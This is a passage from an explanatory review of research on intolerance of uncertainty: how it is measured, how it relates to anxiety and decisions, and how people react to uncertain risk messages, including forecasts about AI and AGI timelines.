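The original Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale contains 27 statements. Respondents rate how well each one describes them, from 1 ("not at all characteristic of me") to 5 ("entirely characteristic of me"), and the ratings are added to give a score between 27 and 135. No item is reverse-scored, according to the scoring instructions in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale (IUS)*. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will therefore score as intolerant.

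Carleton and colleagues cut the scale to 12 statements in *Fearing the unknown* (2007), because many of the original 27 overlapped and studies disagreed about how to group them. Totals on the short form range from 12 to 60. *Childhood behavioral inhibition and attachment* reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two versions, so the short form loses little information.

The 12 statements fall into two groups, or factors, and people tend to answer the items within each group alike. Seven, such as "I can't stand being taken by surprise," are prospective and concern wanting to know what is coming. The other five are inhibitory and concern being stopped by doubt. One of these, "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me," is close to this subject's definition of paralysis. Two people can have the same total and behave quite differently. Someone who scores 40, with 30 prospective points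 and 10 inhibitory ones, might read every AI forecast she can find and then get on with her plans. Someone with 20 of each would be much more likely to say that doubt stops her from acting.

Statistical support for the two groups is weaker than their wide use suggests. *The Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale* (2002) analysed the English 27-item version and found four factors, one of which was that uncertainty leads to an inability to act. The Wisconsin instructions sort the 27 items into groups of 15 and 12, while a Spanish version sorts them into 16 and 11. Wilson reports that in her earlier study of patients with generalised anxiety, only the total on the 12-item form had a meaningful interpretation. The inhibitory score is still the closest thing clinicians have to a measure of paralysis, but it records whether people believe uncertainty paralyses them, not whether they have ever failed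 to take a useful step.

No fixed score separates people who tolerate uncertainty from those who don't. To select patients with high intolerance for a treatment study, Hebert admitted only those who scored at least 58 on the long form. Yet 313 healthy Spanish students averaged 71.7 in a study by Cobos, Quintero and colleagues (2024), *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*. The pandemic may have raised the students' scores, and the two studies used different translations, so a score is most informative when researchers compare it with others from the same sample.

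### How it differs from similar traits

Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Ellsberg demonstrated with his urn, appears only when some probability is unknown. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a very well-established 2% risk of death. The patient faces no ambiguity, but if they can't tolerate uncertainty, they may still be unable to sign the consent form. Ellsberg's player can choose the known odds both times and stop thinking about the urn.

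Need for closure, a term associated with the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski, is the desire for any definite answer rather than continued doubt. Suppose a nurse tells two friends waiting for scan results that their lumps are probably harmless. The one with a high need for closure accepts this and stops thinking about it, while the one with a high intolerance of uncertainty is bothered by "probably" and calls another nurse. When estimates of AI risk run from 0.1% to 25%, a need for closure would favour choosing one figure and moving on, which is closer to dismissal than to paralysis.

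Psychologists also study intolerance of ambiguity. Cobos and colleagues say it concerns a situation that is unclear now, while intolerance of uncertainty concerns what will happen later.

Neuroticism, the general tendency to feel bad, is the hardest trait to separate from intolerance of uncertainty. The two should have different effects when bad news is certain. Cobos and colleagues mention students who would rather learn that they had failed an exam than keep waiting for the result. A student who mainly hates uncertainty should feel some relief at the news, while one who is high in neuroticism but tolerates uncertainty well should only be more upset. Questionnaires largely fail to separate the traits. Among the Spanish students, intolerance of uncertainty correlated at 0.76 with trait anxiety, a close relative of neuroticism, so the two scores shared more than half of their variation. A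 review by Jailani, Yusooff and colleagues, *The Role of Intolerance of Uncertainty in Anxiety Disorders*, cites research in which intolerance of uncertainty partly accounts for the link between neuroticism and anxiety symptoms. Carleton would expect that result, but with scores this similar it is hard to tell which trait comes first.

### Links with anxiety, depression and obsessions

Wilson cites two meta-analyses that put the correlation between intolerance of uncertainty and excessive worry at 0.57, so either score accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. McEvoy, Hyett and colleagues (2019) report that the trait is also associated with a range of disorders, and their own meta-analysis covers obsessive-compulsive disorder, depression, eating disorders and several kinds of anxiety. According to Jailani and colleagues, the links with generalised anxiety, social anxiety and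 obsessive-compulsive disorder often remain after researchers adjust for depression. Hebert reports that among people without a diagnosis, the trait is more closely associated with worry than with depressive symptoms, obsessions or panic.

These correlations come from people who fill in one questionnaire about uncertainty and another about their symptoms, often in the same sitting. Some statements on the uncertainty scale are themselves about distress, such as "Uncertainty makes me vulnerable, unhappy, or sad." A worried person will agree with that partly because she is worried. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* notes that the wording resembles that of anxiety scales and acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what the scale measures.

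A correlation also can't show that intolerance of uncertainty causes worry. Studies that follow people over time are a little more helpful. Wilson describes one that followed adolescents for five years, in which changes in intolerance of uncertainty partly accounted for changes in worry, and a treatment study in which intolerance fell before worry did. But something else, such as a calmer home life, could have reduced both.

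### Raising and lowering it in the laboratory

Experiments can give better evidence about causes because researchers decide who receives which treatment. In 2000 Ladouceur and colleagues gave volunteers $20 to play a computerised roulette game. They told the volunteers that any winnings would go to a charitable foundation, which the researchers had invented, but only if the volunteers finished with at least $20. To increase some players' uncertainty, the experimenter told them that their chances of winning were much lower than in previous studies, and told the others that their chances were high. The first group reported more worry.

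Mosca, Lauriola and Carleton (2016), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty*, object that Ladouceur's team did not measure worry before the game, and that the instructions may have changed how risky the game seemed instead of how uncertain. The second objection is serious, because a player who expects to lose may be just as certain of the outcome as one who expects to win, and expecting a worse outcome could be enough to worry her.

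Mosca and colleagues instead asked 43 students to name a bad event that might happen to them, such as failing an exam, and to write down what could follow from it. Later that day, half read aloud statements about how hard it is not to know the future, and the other half read aloud statements about being untroubled by an unknown future. Students who had read the intolerant statements then scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty and felt worse, but the difference in worry was not statistically significant. A second study with 169 students found a difference in worry, but students who read the calming statements did no better than a control group. In both studies, the questions covered almost the same subject as the statements, so some students may have repeated what they had just read.

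The closest laboratory test of paralysis is *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness* (Appel and Gerlach, 2025), in which 301 German speakers gave advice to a fictional woman called Sarah. One group advised a reckless Sarah to take uncertainty more seriously, and another advised an overcautious Sarah to tolerate it better. A control group advised her on her diet. Participants then described an important decision they hadn't yet made and chose one of four lotteries, which ranged from a 40% chance of £4 to a 10% chance of £16 and were all worth about £1.60 on average. For both decisions, they rated statements such as "I become anxious when making this decision."

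| Group's average score | Told to take uncertainty more seriously | Told to tolerate it better | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerance of uncertainty (0–100) | 56.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Indecisiveness about the lottery (11–55) | 22.7 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| Indecisiveness about their own decision (11–55) | 36.3 | 34.4 | 36.7 |

With the two decisions combined, people who had urged Sarah to take uncertainty more seriously were more indecisive than those who had urged her to relax. Most of the difference came from the lottery. The difference in people's own decisions, which are closer to real life, was too small to be reliable.

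Relative to the control group, advising more caution raised intolerance of uncertainty but did not reliably raise indecisiveness. Advising more tolerance lowered indecisiveness but not intolerance. These results fit poorly with the idea that intolerance caused the indecision, since the two should then have changed in the same groups.

Appel, Mattes and Gerlach (2026) repeated the experiment, without the control group, on 154 people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. *The Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty on Indecisiveness* reports that the exercise again shifted intolerance of uncertainty, with averages of 63.0 and 53.8 in the two groups. Indecisiveness about the lottery was almost the same in both groups, at 34.2 and 34.3. A further analysis found an indirect effect, in which the exercise changed intolerance and more intolerant patients were more indecisive. But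 the researchers randomly assigned only the exercise, so the link between intolerance and indecisiveness is still a correlation.

### Do intolerant people choose differently?

Researchers can also get around the limits of questionnaires by watching what people do. Early results suggested that people with high scores demand more evidence before deciding. Hebert cites a 1997 experiment by Ladouceur, Talbot and Dugas in which people with high intolerance of uncertainty needed more cues before responding to ambiguous tasks. Many later studies used the "beads task", in which people draw beads from a container one at a time and stop when they feel ready to judge the mix of colours inside. Paul and colleagues report that some studies linked intolerance of uncertainty to behaviour in the task and others did not.

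A 2011 study by Christian Luhmann and colleagues seemed to show that intolerance of uncertainty makes people choose badly. In each of 100 rounds, 50 volunteers could take a 50% chance of 4 cents immediately or wait for a 70% chance of 6 cents. The wait varied unpredictably, between 5 and 20 seconds in the version that Cobos and colleagues describe. Waiting earned 4.2 cents per round on average, and not waiting earned 2. Choosing early didn't end the session sooner, because the computer added the time saved to the pause before the next round. Volunteers with high intolerance of uncertainty waited less often, apparently giving up money to avoid a few seconds of uncertainty.

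Cobos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 313 students, enough to detect an effect about a third as large as the original. The correlation between intolerance of uncertainty and waiting was 0.01. The task could detect other differences between people, since students who generally discount delayed rewards waited less. Cobos and colleagues think Luhmann's hypothesis may still be right but that this task can't show it.

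Paul and colleagues tested whether intolerance of uncertainty affects medical choices. They asked 100 people to make 120 choices between hypothetical painkillers with possible side effects. Participants read the probabilities in half of the choices and had to learn them by sampling outcomes in the other half. The group as a whole gave side effects extra weight and treated unlikely ones as more likely than they were. Neither tendency was stronger in people who scored high on intolerance of uncertainty. The choices had no real consequences, and people with a diagnosed disorder might have responded differently.

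Intolerance of uncertainty therefore predicts other questionnaire answers much better than it predicts choices. The trait may affect how people feel about a decision more than which option they choose, or it may matter only when the choice has real consequences.

Research on how people learn that a threat has passed is less settled. In a typical study, a harmless signal comes before something unpleasant until people react to the signal alone. The unpleasant part then stops, and researchers measure how fast the reaction fades (extinction). Earlier work had linked intolerance of uncertainty to slower extinction. *Investigating the relationship between intolerance of uncertainty and threat extinction learning* (Steggles, Biagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people over two days and found no consistent link. Intolerance of uncertainty was related to some of the participants' ratings but not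 to how much they sweated. However, the group as a whole showed no extinction, so the experiment was a poor test of who learns safety more slowly.

### Treatment by experiment

Therapists can treat intolerance of uncertainty by having patients test their beliefs about uncertainty. In Hebert's account, something new, ambiguous or unpredictable makes a person uncertain, which activates a catastrophic belief. A worker with an unfamiliar task might think, "If I'm uncertain, I can't move forward." She becomes anxious, imagines losing her job and her home, and puts off the task. She can test the belief because it is a prediction about what she can do while uncertain.

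A behavioural experiment has six steps in Hebert's protocol:

1. Identify the problem.
2. Identify the belief about uncertainty to test.
3. Write down what the belief predicts, along with other possible outcomes.
4. Plan when, where, how and with whom to run the experiment.
5. Carry it out and record what happened.
6. Consider what the result says about the belief.

The worker might predict that she will produce nothing, then spend an hour on the task without asking anyone for reassurance. If she produces a rough draft, her prediction was wrong. The registry entry for one trial, Veeva's *A single component CBT for GAD*, gives a very similar belief as its example: "uncertainty makes me unable to act." Older therapies repeatedly put patients in uncertain situations so that they would get used to them. The experiments also try to change what patients believe.

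Hebert tried 12 weekly sessions with seven patients who had lived with generalised anxiety for 20 years on average. Six were functioning moderately or very well afterwards and still were six months later. Sudden improvements in intolerance of uncertainty tended to come before sudden improvements in other measures. With only seven patients and no comparison group, the study can't establish much.

*Behavioral Experiments for Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2022), a later and larger trial, randomly assigned 60 adults to 12 one-hour sessions or a waiting list. Treated patients improved more in disorder severity, worry, depression, physical anxiety and intolerance of uncertainty. The gains lasted through 12 months of follow-up, but by then the waiting-list group had also been treated, so there was no untreated group left for comparison. Wilson tested a much shorter version, with two one-hour sessions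 by video call, on 40 patients. Worry fell more among those she treated than among those on the waiting list.

Comparing treatment with a waiting list shows that it works better than no treatment, but not that experiments with uncertainty are what make it work. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. *The impact of psychological treatment on intolerance of uncertainty* (2023), a meta-analysis that became a chapter of Wilson's thesis, pooled 26 studies of 1,199 patients, whose intolerance scores fell by 0.88 standard deviations during treatment. Therapies that targeted uncertainty throughout did better than general cognitive-behavioural therapy by the end of treatment, but this advantage had disappeared by follow-up.

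Näsling, Åström and colleagues (2024) pooled 22 studies in *Effect of Psychotherapy on Intolerance of Uncertainty*. Psychotherapy lowered intolerance of uncertainty by 0.94 standard deviations compared with passive controls such as a waiting list, but had no significant effect compared with active controls. In a Swedish pilot study with 64 patients, *Intolerance-of-uncertainty therapy versus metacognitive therapy for generalized anxiety disorder*, worry fell substantially in both groups, but fell further with metacognitive therapy, which concentrates on beliefs about worrying. The comparison is rough because the therapists had brief training and followed the treatment manuals only weakly to moderately.

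The patients in these trials had a diagnosed disorder, and most of the treatments took many hours with a therapist. The results provide little evidence about whether the same exercises would help a mentally healthy reader who feels stuck over AI forecasts.

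## How people who differ in tolerance react to the same message

Most experiments on intolerance of uncertainty have asked people to play games, choose between lotteries or think about their own worries, so they don't show how readers who differ in tolerance react to the same uncertain forecast. To find out, researchers need to test more and less uncertain versions of a message on such readers.

That design distinguishes two possibilities. Intolerant people may worry more than others whatever they read, or the uncertainty in a message may add more to their worry than to other people's. Only the second would make tolerance a moderator, a trait that changes the size or direction of a message's effect. Suppose a single date for AGI gives tolerant readers a worry score of 3 and intolerant readers a score of 5, while a range of dates gives them 4 and 6. Intolerant readers worry more about both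 versions, but the range adds one point for both groups, so tolerance is not a moderator in this example.

### An invented infection

Rosen and Knäuper (2009), in *A Little Uncertainty Goes a Long Way*, came close to this design by making up a disease. They gave 220 university students who were or had been sexually active a sheet about "bacillosis virus", a fictional sexually transmitted infection. One version used facts about the human papillomavirus (HPV), which is very common, can go undetected and is hard to avoid, so readers had little idea whether they carried the fictional virus. The other version left them less uncertain about whether they had it.

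Rosen and Knäuper also tried to change how tolerant of uncertainty the students felt during the session. Before seeing a sheet, the students marked statements about uncertainty as true or false. Half got statements with the word "occasionally", which makes it easy to agree, and the rest got statements with "almost always", which makes it hard. The students then received false feedback. Those who had agreed with enough statements read "You do not tolerate uncertainty well", along with a warning that uncertainty can leave a person unable to act, and the others read the opposite.

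| Group | People | Asked for an information pack | Took the sheet | Worry (standard deviations from the overall average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told they were intolerant, uncertain sheet | 30 | 40% | 50% | +0.53 |
| Told they were intolerant, clearer sheet | 29 | 17% | 28% | −0.18 |
| Told they were tolerant, uncertain sheet | 53 | 17% | 43% | +0.10 |
| Told they were tolerant, clearer sheet | 41 | 7% | 41% | −0.43 |

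Students who thought they were intolerant of uncertainty and read the uncertain sheet worried the most. They also looked for the most information, even though they had just read that uncertainty might stop them from acting. Average worry after the uncertain sheet was still low, at 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Rosen and Knäuper conclude that intolerance and an uncertain message reinforce each other, but their raw averages support this only weakly. The uncertain sheet raised worry by 0.71 standard deviations among students who thought they were intolerant and by 0.53 among the others. The 0.18 difference is well within the margin of error for groups this small, and so is the difference in information seeking. The reinforcing effect was statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for the students' earlier anxiety, worry and intolerance, and for how much they wanted to find out whether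 they had the virus. But the students reported that wish after reading the sheet, which may have changed it, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the result.

The groups were also not fully random. Rosen and Knäuper excluded 67 students, 40 of them because they agreed with so many statements that they received the wrong feedback. These students had been especially intolerant to begin with, so excluding them left the "tolerant" groups with people who really were more tolerant. The sheets may also have differed in more than uncertainty, because an infection that is common and hard to avoid is more threatening as well as more uncertain.

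Rosen and Knäuper report that their 2007 experiment had also found that making people feel intolerant of uncertainty led them to seek more information. *Uncertain world*, a study of children, found that those with higher intolerance scores did not worry significantly more, and it found no sign that more uncertain trials affected them differently. An exploratory analysis suggested that the expected pattern might appear in older children.

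### A number or a range

Expert forecasts of AI usually come as ranges, and the closest medical equivalent is an estimate of a person's cancer risk. In *Laypersons' responses to the communication of uncertainty regarding cancer risk estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues presented hypothetical estimates to focus groups. According to van der Bles and colleagues' summary, most of the 48 American adults worried more when told that their risk of colon cancer was "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than when told it was 9%. Others worried less or didn't mind either way.

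Much the same team then ran two online experiments with adults aged 40 and over, reported in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (2011). In the first, 240 people saw a risk estimate as a single figure or a range, either in text or on a bar graph running from 0 to 100%. The range raised worry in text, but van der Bles and colleagues report that it lowered worry on the graph, possibly because a band from 5 to 13% looks short and low on that scale. In the second, 135 other people saw fuller versions of both formats, and the difference between text and graph disappeared.

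The effect of the range also depended on optimism, a general expectation that things will turn out well, measured by questionnaire. Van der Bles and colleagues report that people low in optimism worried more after seeing a range than after a single figure, while those high in optimism worried less. This is a clear case of moderation, because the same message moved people in opposite directions, and an average over all readers would have hidden part of the effect. Han, Klein and colleagues (2012) found in *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates* that optimism also moderated the effect of a moving display that showed the role of chance in cancer risk.

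But someone can hate not knowing and still expect good news, so optimism isn't the same as tolerance of uncertainty. The cancer experiments are good evidence that a range worries some readers and reassures others, but only indirect evidence that intolerance of uncertainty determines who reacts which way.

### Disliking uncertainty and looking away

People who are intolerant of ambiguity may not always look for more information, so an uncertain message could lead some of them to dismiss a risk. Simonovic, Taber and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs*, analyzed a survey of 3,433 American adults. Respondents said whether they would still be willing to try a medical test or treatment if experts had conflicting opinions about it. Those less willing to try it worried less about cancer, trusted doctors less and were less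 likely to have looked for health information. Simonovic and colleagues had predicted that they would worry more.

The survey can't establish that low worry and little curiosity are signs of dismissal, though they look like it. It measured tolerance with a single question about willingness to try a disputed treatment, which a cautious person might well refuse without disliking uncertainty. Someone who isn't worried about cancer also has little reason to risk such a treatment. Respondents also said whether they agreed that there were so many recommendations about preventing cancer that it was hard to know which to follow. Those who agreed were more likely to avoid information about their own risk and less likely to think cancer preventable. Answers to this question had no statistical relationship with willingness to try a disputed treatment, so finding the evidence confusing seems to be different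 from disliking confusion.

Other research links dislike of uncertainty with avoidance. *Individual differences in aversion*, by Han, Williams and colleagues, found that people averse to medical ambiguity were more pessimistic about several cancer-screening tests. Rosen and Knäuper describe a 1993 study in which Brouwers and Sorrentino sorted people by "uncertainty orientation", meaning whether they like to resolve uncertainty or prefer to avoid it. Those who liked to resolve it were more likely to seek health information.

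These results may conflict because more information could answer the reader's question in some cases but not others. A student who fears an infection can take a test and get an answer, but a patient whose doctors disagree may read for weeks and find only more disagreement. Intolerant people may search for information when they expect an answer and avoid it when they don't, though none of these studies tested this directly. Questions about advanced AI are more like the patient's.

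### Two pandemics

People in a pandemic face the same uncertain threat, although they may hear different things about it. *Intolerance of uncertainty, appraisals, coping, and anxiety* (2014) reports a survey of 1,027 adults during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. People who were more intolerant of uncertainty saw the virus as more threatening and felt that they and others had less control over it. They also relied more on emotion-focused coping, which means managing the feelings that the threat causes. People who felt less control were more anxious and used less problem-focused coping, which means doing something about the threat.

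This closely resembles the route to denial in Witte's model of fear, in which people who feel threatened but helpless manage their fear instead of the danger. It is also some of the best evidence for a path from intolerance to paralysis. But everyone answered all the questions at about the same time, and the researchers chose the order of the steps. Anxiety could just as well make people feel less in control and rate themselves as less tolerant.

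In *Computationally-defined markers of uncertainty aversion predict emotional responses during a global pandemic*, Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2022) had 479 Americans play a gambling game with points on 14 March 2020, three days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. In some rounds, participants chose between a gain of a stated size and a gain of unknown size. Those who avoided the unknown gains felt more threatened by the virus and more anxious about it. Eight weeks later, their estimates of how likely they were to be infected had risen more than other people's.

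The game avoids the overlap between questionnaires about uncertainty and questionnaires about anxiety. But the study was exploratory, only 260 people returned for the follow-up, and the players won no money. Wise and colleagues report these links for guaranteed gains, one of four kinds of ambiguity in the game. Players also didn't know the size of the prize, whereas in Ellsberg's urn the unknown is the probability of winning.

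Unlike the other two studies, *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) varied what people read, in an experiment with 1,497 American adults in May and June 2020. Some read basic facts about the disease, and others read the same facts plus material on what scientists didn't know. The added uncertainty made people more worried and raised their estimate of their own chance of infection, but it did not change whether they planned to take precautions or be vaccinated. Some participants also read that such uncertainty is to be expected, and they worried no more than those who had read only the basic facts.

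Age changed how the messages affected people's plans to take precautions, and political affiliation changed how they affected worry. Han and colleagues had listed aversion to ambiguity and optimism among the traits that might matter, but their analysis tested age, gender, race, politics and health literacy as moderators. The experiment shows that uncertainty can raise worry without stopping people from planning to act, but it did not test whether this holds for the least tolerant readers.

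### Reading a range to suit oneself

People also differ substantially in how they think likelihood is distributed across a range, as *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found for ranges of both probabilities and outcomes. With the estimates of 0.1% and 25% for an AI catastrophe, a reader who treats every value between them as equally likely gets an average risk of 12.55%. A reader who thinks in multiples, so that 0.1% to 1% seems as likely as 1% to 10%, gets about 4.5%. Both calculations are correct, because the two estimates don't specify how likely the values in between are.

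Highly numerate people can still misread a range. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, they judged ranges more accurately overall but were more inclined to assume that all the values were about equally likely, which gives too much weight to the ends when the middle is likeliest. Education also affects whether people accept a range. Van der Bles and colleagues describe focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much screening reduces breast cancer deaths, with a band showing the uncertainty. The band confused less educated women and lowered their trust in the information, while more educated women generally wanted patients to see it. Studies have found similar differences between less and more numerate people.

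People can also read a vague range wishfully or fearfully. Dieckmann and other colleagues followed *At Home on the Range?* with *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), which reports two studies of how people's motives and worldviews affect the distribution they imagine behind a range. Readers tended to see a distribution that suited them, even after the researchers adjusted for numeracy and general reasoning ability. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Given "0.1% to 25%", someone who thinks AI is overhyped could assume the true figure is near the bottom, someone alarmed about AI could assume it is near the top, and both would feel that the experts agreed with them.

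Prior views don't always lead people to use uncertainty as an excuse. *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* reports a survey in which messages that admitted uncertainty about COVID-19 seemed especially likely to motivate people who were sceptical of the government's containment measures. The survey asked about hypothetical messages and didn't record what people did, but the answers suggest that admitting uncertainty may motivate sceptics more than a confident message would.

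Need for closure should matter too, since a reader who wants any definite answer can take one number from a range and ignore the rest. Rosen and Knäuper's experiment can't separate need for closure from intolerance of uncertainty, because they added eight statements from the Need for Closure Scale to their questionnaire, including one about disliking situations where it isn't clear what will happen.

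### Anxiety about AI

Research on tolerance of uncertainty and AI consists mostly of surveys about anxiety. The largest described here, *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students* (2026), surveyed 2,176 students at universities in central China, using the 12-item uncertainty scale and a 21-item scale of AI anxiety. Students at least one standard deviation above the mean for intolerance of uncertainty averaged 3.78 out of 7 for AI anxiety, while those at least one standard deviation below it averaged 2.39.

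Students who were less tolerant of uncertainty were a good deal more anxious about AI. The survey's abstract also reports that the links between AI anxiety and stress, a clear sense of who one is, and skill at setting and pursuing goals varied with intolerance of uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the three results reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* was between 0.076 and 0.091) once the researchers used a stricter method that allowed for uneven scatter and outliers in the data.

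The researchers expected stress to be more closely linked to AI anxiety in intolerant students, but the link was about half as strong as in tolerant students (a slope of 0.19, against 0.39). They suggest that intolerant students are already anxious about AI, so extra stress adds little. If that is right, a worrying AI forecast might raise anxiety less in intolerant readers than in tolerant ones, though the intolerant readers would still end up more anxious.

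Eight of the 21 statements used to measure "AI anxiety" concern learning about AI, such as being anxious about taking a class on it, and six concern losing jobs to it. Others are about misuse or a fear of humanlike machines. Agreeing with these is quite different from worrying intensely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the students didn't read any forecast before answering.

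*Intolerance of Uncertainty and Future Anxiety* (2026) surveyed 494 Turkish adults, most of them university students. People who were less tolerant of uncertainty were more anxious about the future. Part of this link was statistically explained by how risky they thought digital technology was and how anxious they were about AI. The researchers' interpretation is that intolerance leads to a sense of digital risk, then to AI anxiety, then to anxiety about the future. The answers can fit that chain without showing that it runs in that direction. For example, a student who dreads the future after failing to find work might then come to see AI as a threat and conclude that she can't stand uncertainty.

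The survey of 1,151 adults in *The Social Anatomy of AI Anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) did not measure intolerance, but it suggests that how capable people feel with technology is also worth watching. People who felt more capable were less anxious about AI, as Witte's idea of self-efficacy would predict. Age made no significant difference, and people who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than those who didn't. The strongest predictors of AI anxiety were other fears about technology, but these overlap so much with AI anxiety that they explain little.

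The surveys of AI anxiety recorded how people felt, but didn't ask whether anxious people did anything useful or had trouble functioning in daily life. Research on climate change measures these separately. Mouguiama-Daouda, McNally and Heeren (2026), in *Intolerance of uncertainty and climate change experience as driving forces*, asked 728 people in several countries about their climate anxiety, their efforts to protect the environment and any impairment in their daily lives. An anxious person can score high on both effort and impairment, for example if she insulates her house and also can't concentrate at work.

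Mouguiama-Daouda and colleagues mapped how the answers depended on one another, and found that intolerance of uncertainty and personal experience of climate change were "driving forces" in the network. An arrow from intolerance to anxiety means that the pattern of answers fits that direction best. It does not come from an experiment that lowered people's intolerance and measured whether their anxiety fell. The method also assumes there are no loops, so it could not detect anxiety making people less tolerant, which then made them more anxious.

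### Testing this with an AI forecast

None of the AI surveys randomly varied what people read, so claims about how tolerance changes reactions to an AI forecast are inferred from research on infections, cancer and pandemics. A direct test could use the LEAP panel's timelines. Half the participants would read that the median expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The others would read the same sentence plus the range, 2039 to 2065. Everyone would fill in the 12-item scale some days earlier, so the forecast couldn't affect their scores. Afterwards the researchers would measure worry, indecision, trouble with everyday life and whether people took a useful step that required some time.

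The existing evidence suggests these predictions, some more firmly than others:

- Readers with high total scores would worry more about the range than about the single date, while readers with low scores would react to both in much the same way. Rosen and Knäuper's results point in this direction, but the Chinese survey gives some reason to expect the reverse.
- Readers with high prospective scores, who want to know what is coming, would look for more information at first. Since no amount of reading will settle when AGI arrives, some might keep searching without doing anything else, and others might give up on the subject.
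- Readers with high inhibitory scores, who say that doubt stops them, would take fewer useful steps, especially if the message suggested none. The H1N1 survey fits this. The scale's poor record at predicting choices in the laboratory counts against it.
- Readers with low scores would stay calm. Their calm could be a proportionate response or dismissal, and the researchers would have to ask for their reasons to know which.
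- Readers' existing opinions would matter whatever their tolerance, with worried readers looking at 2039 and sceptics at 2065.

The experiment would need many more people than the 153 Rosen and Knäuper analysed. If the range raised worry by 0.18 standard deviations more in intolerant readers than in tolerant ones, as their raw averages suggest, researchers would need about 3,900 people in four equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

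## Ranges in words, numbers and charts

In the cancer experiment, a range raised worry when written in text but lowered it when shown on a bar graph, which suggests that a message's effect depends on its form as well as its reader.

*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists precise values ("there is a 0.5 chance"), ranges ("between 0.3 and 0.6") and phrases ("it is not very likely") as ways of expressing an uncertain estimate. A single value doesn't show how far off it might be. A range does, but it doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Adding a central value gives some of that information. A verbal hedge such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" expresses doubt without showing how much. A chart can show the whole distribution to people who know how to read it.

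### Does a range cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear was justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

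In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some readers saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Readers reacted similarly to the three topics, so the averages below combine them.

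| Average rating (higher means more) | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the small drop in trust was not statistically significant. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28.

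The second experiment varied the width of the range around the unemployment figure. The original range was a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of ranges calculated in this way contain the true value. Some readers saw a 68% interval, from 1,448,500 to 1,519,500, and others a 99.99% interval, from 1,342,000 to 1,626,000. (The paper's results section swaps the 68% and 99.99% labels, but its methods section has them right.) All three ranges describe the same data with the same error, and the wider ones are wider only because they are calculated to contain the true value more often. Readers who see only the end points can't know this, and might take a narrow range as a sign of better data.

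The width of the range mattered little and did not reliably change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers trusted the number and its source slightly more with the narrowest ranges and mildest phrases than with the middle ones (4.06 against 3.75 for the number, and 4.34 against 4.01 for the source), but the widest did not differ significantly from either. Readers apparently noticed the range but could not judge whether it was wide. Even the widest extended less than 10% either side of the estimate, so the experiment provides little evidence about a range as wide as 0.1% to 25%.

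In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Seven versions of the story expressed uncertainty about that figure in different ways. A range of 17,000 to 215,000 beside the central figure hardly affected trust in the number. The same range without the central figure lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation, as did "116,000 (±99,000)" and an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty. The word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. None of the versions lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures.

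The fourth experiment used a more divisive number, net migration from the European Union to Britain, which the story gave as 101,000 with a range of 68,000 to 132,000. Again, only the explicit verbal statement lowered trust in the number. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less overall, but they reacted to the added uncertainty like everyone else.

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, a range with a central figure lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range's effect on that trust was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

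The field experiment ran on 15 October 2019 in a BBC article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Each reader saw the new rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers answered a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19) but had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. The range included the old rate of 3.8%, so an attentive reader had some reason to wonder whether unemployment had risen.

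These results are good evidence that an official source loses very little trust by giving a range with a central figure. They don't show that people understood the range, and the BBC readers who took part already trusted the statisticians a good deal. A small loss of trust in the number may be right, because someone who learns that unemployment may have fallen by anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000 should rely less on the central figure of 116,000. The messages didn't affect people's mood either, but few readers would feel personally threatened by a national unemployment figure.

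### Reading from the top of the range

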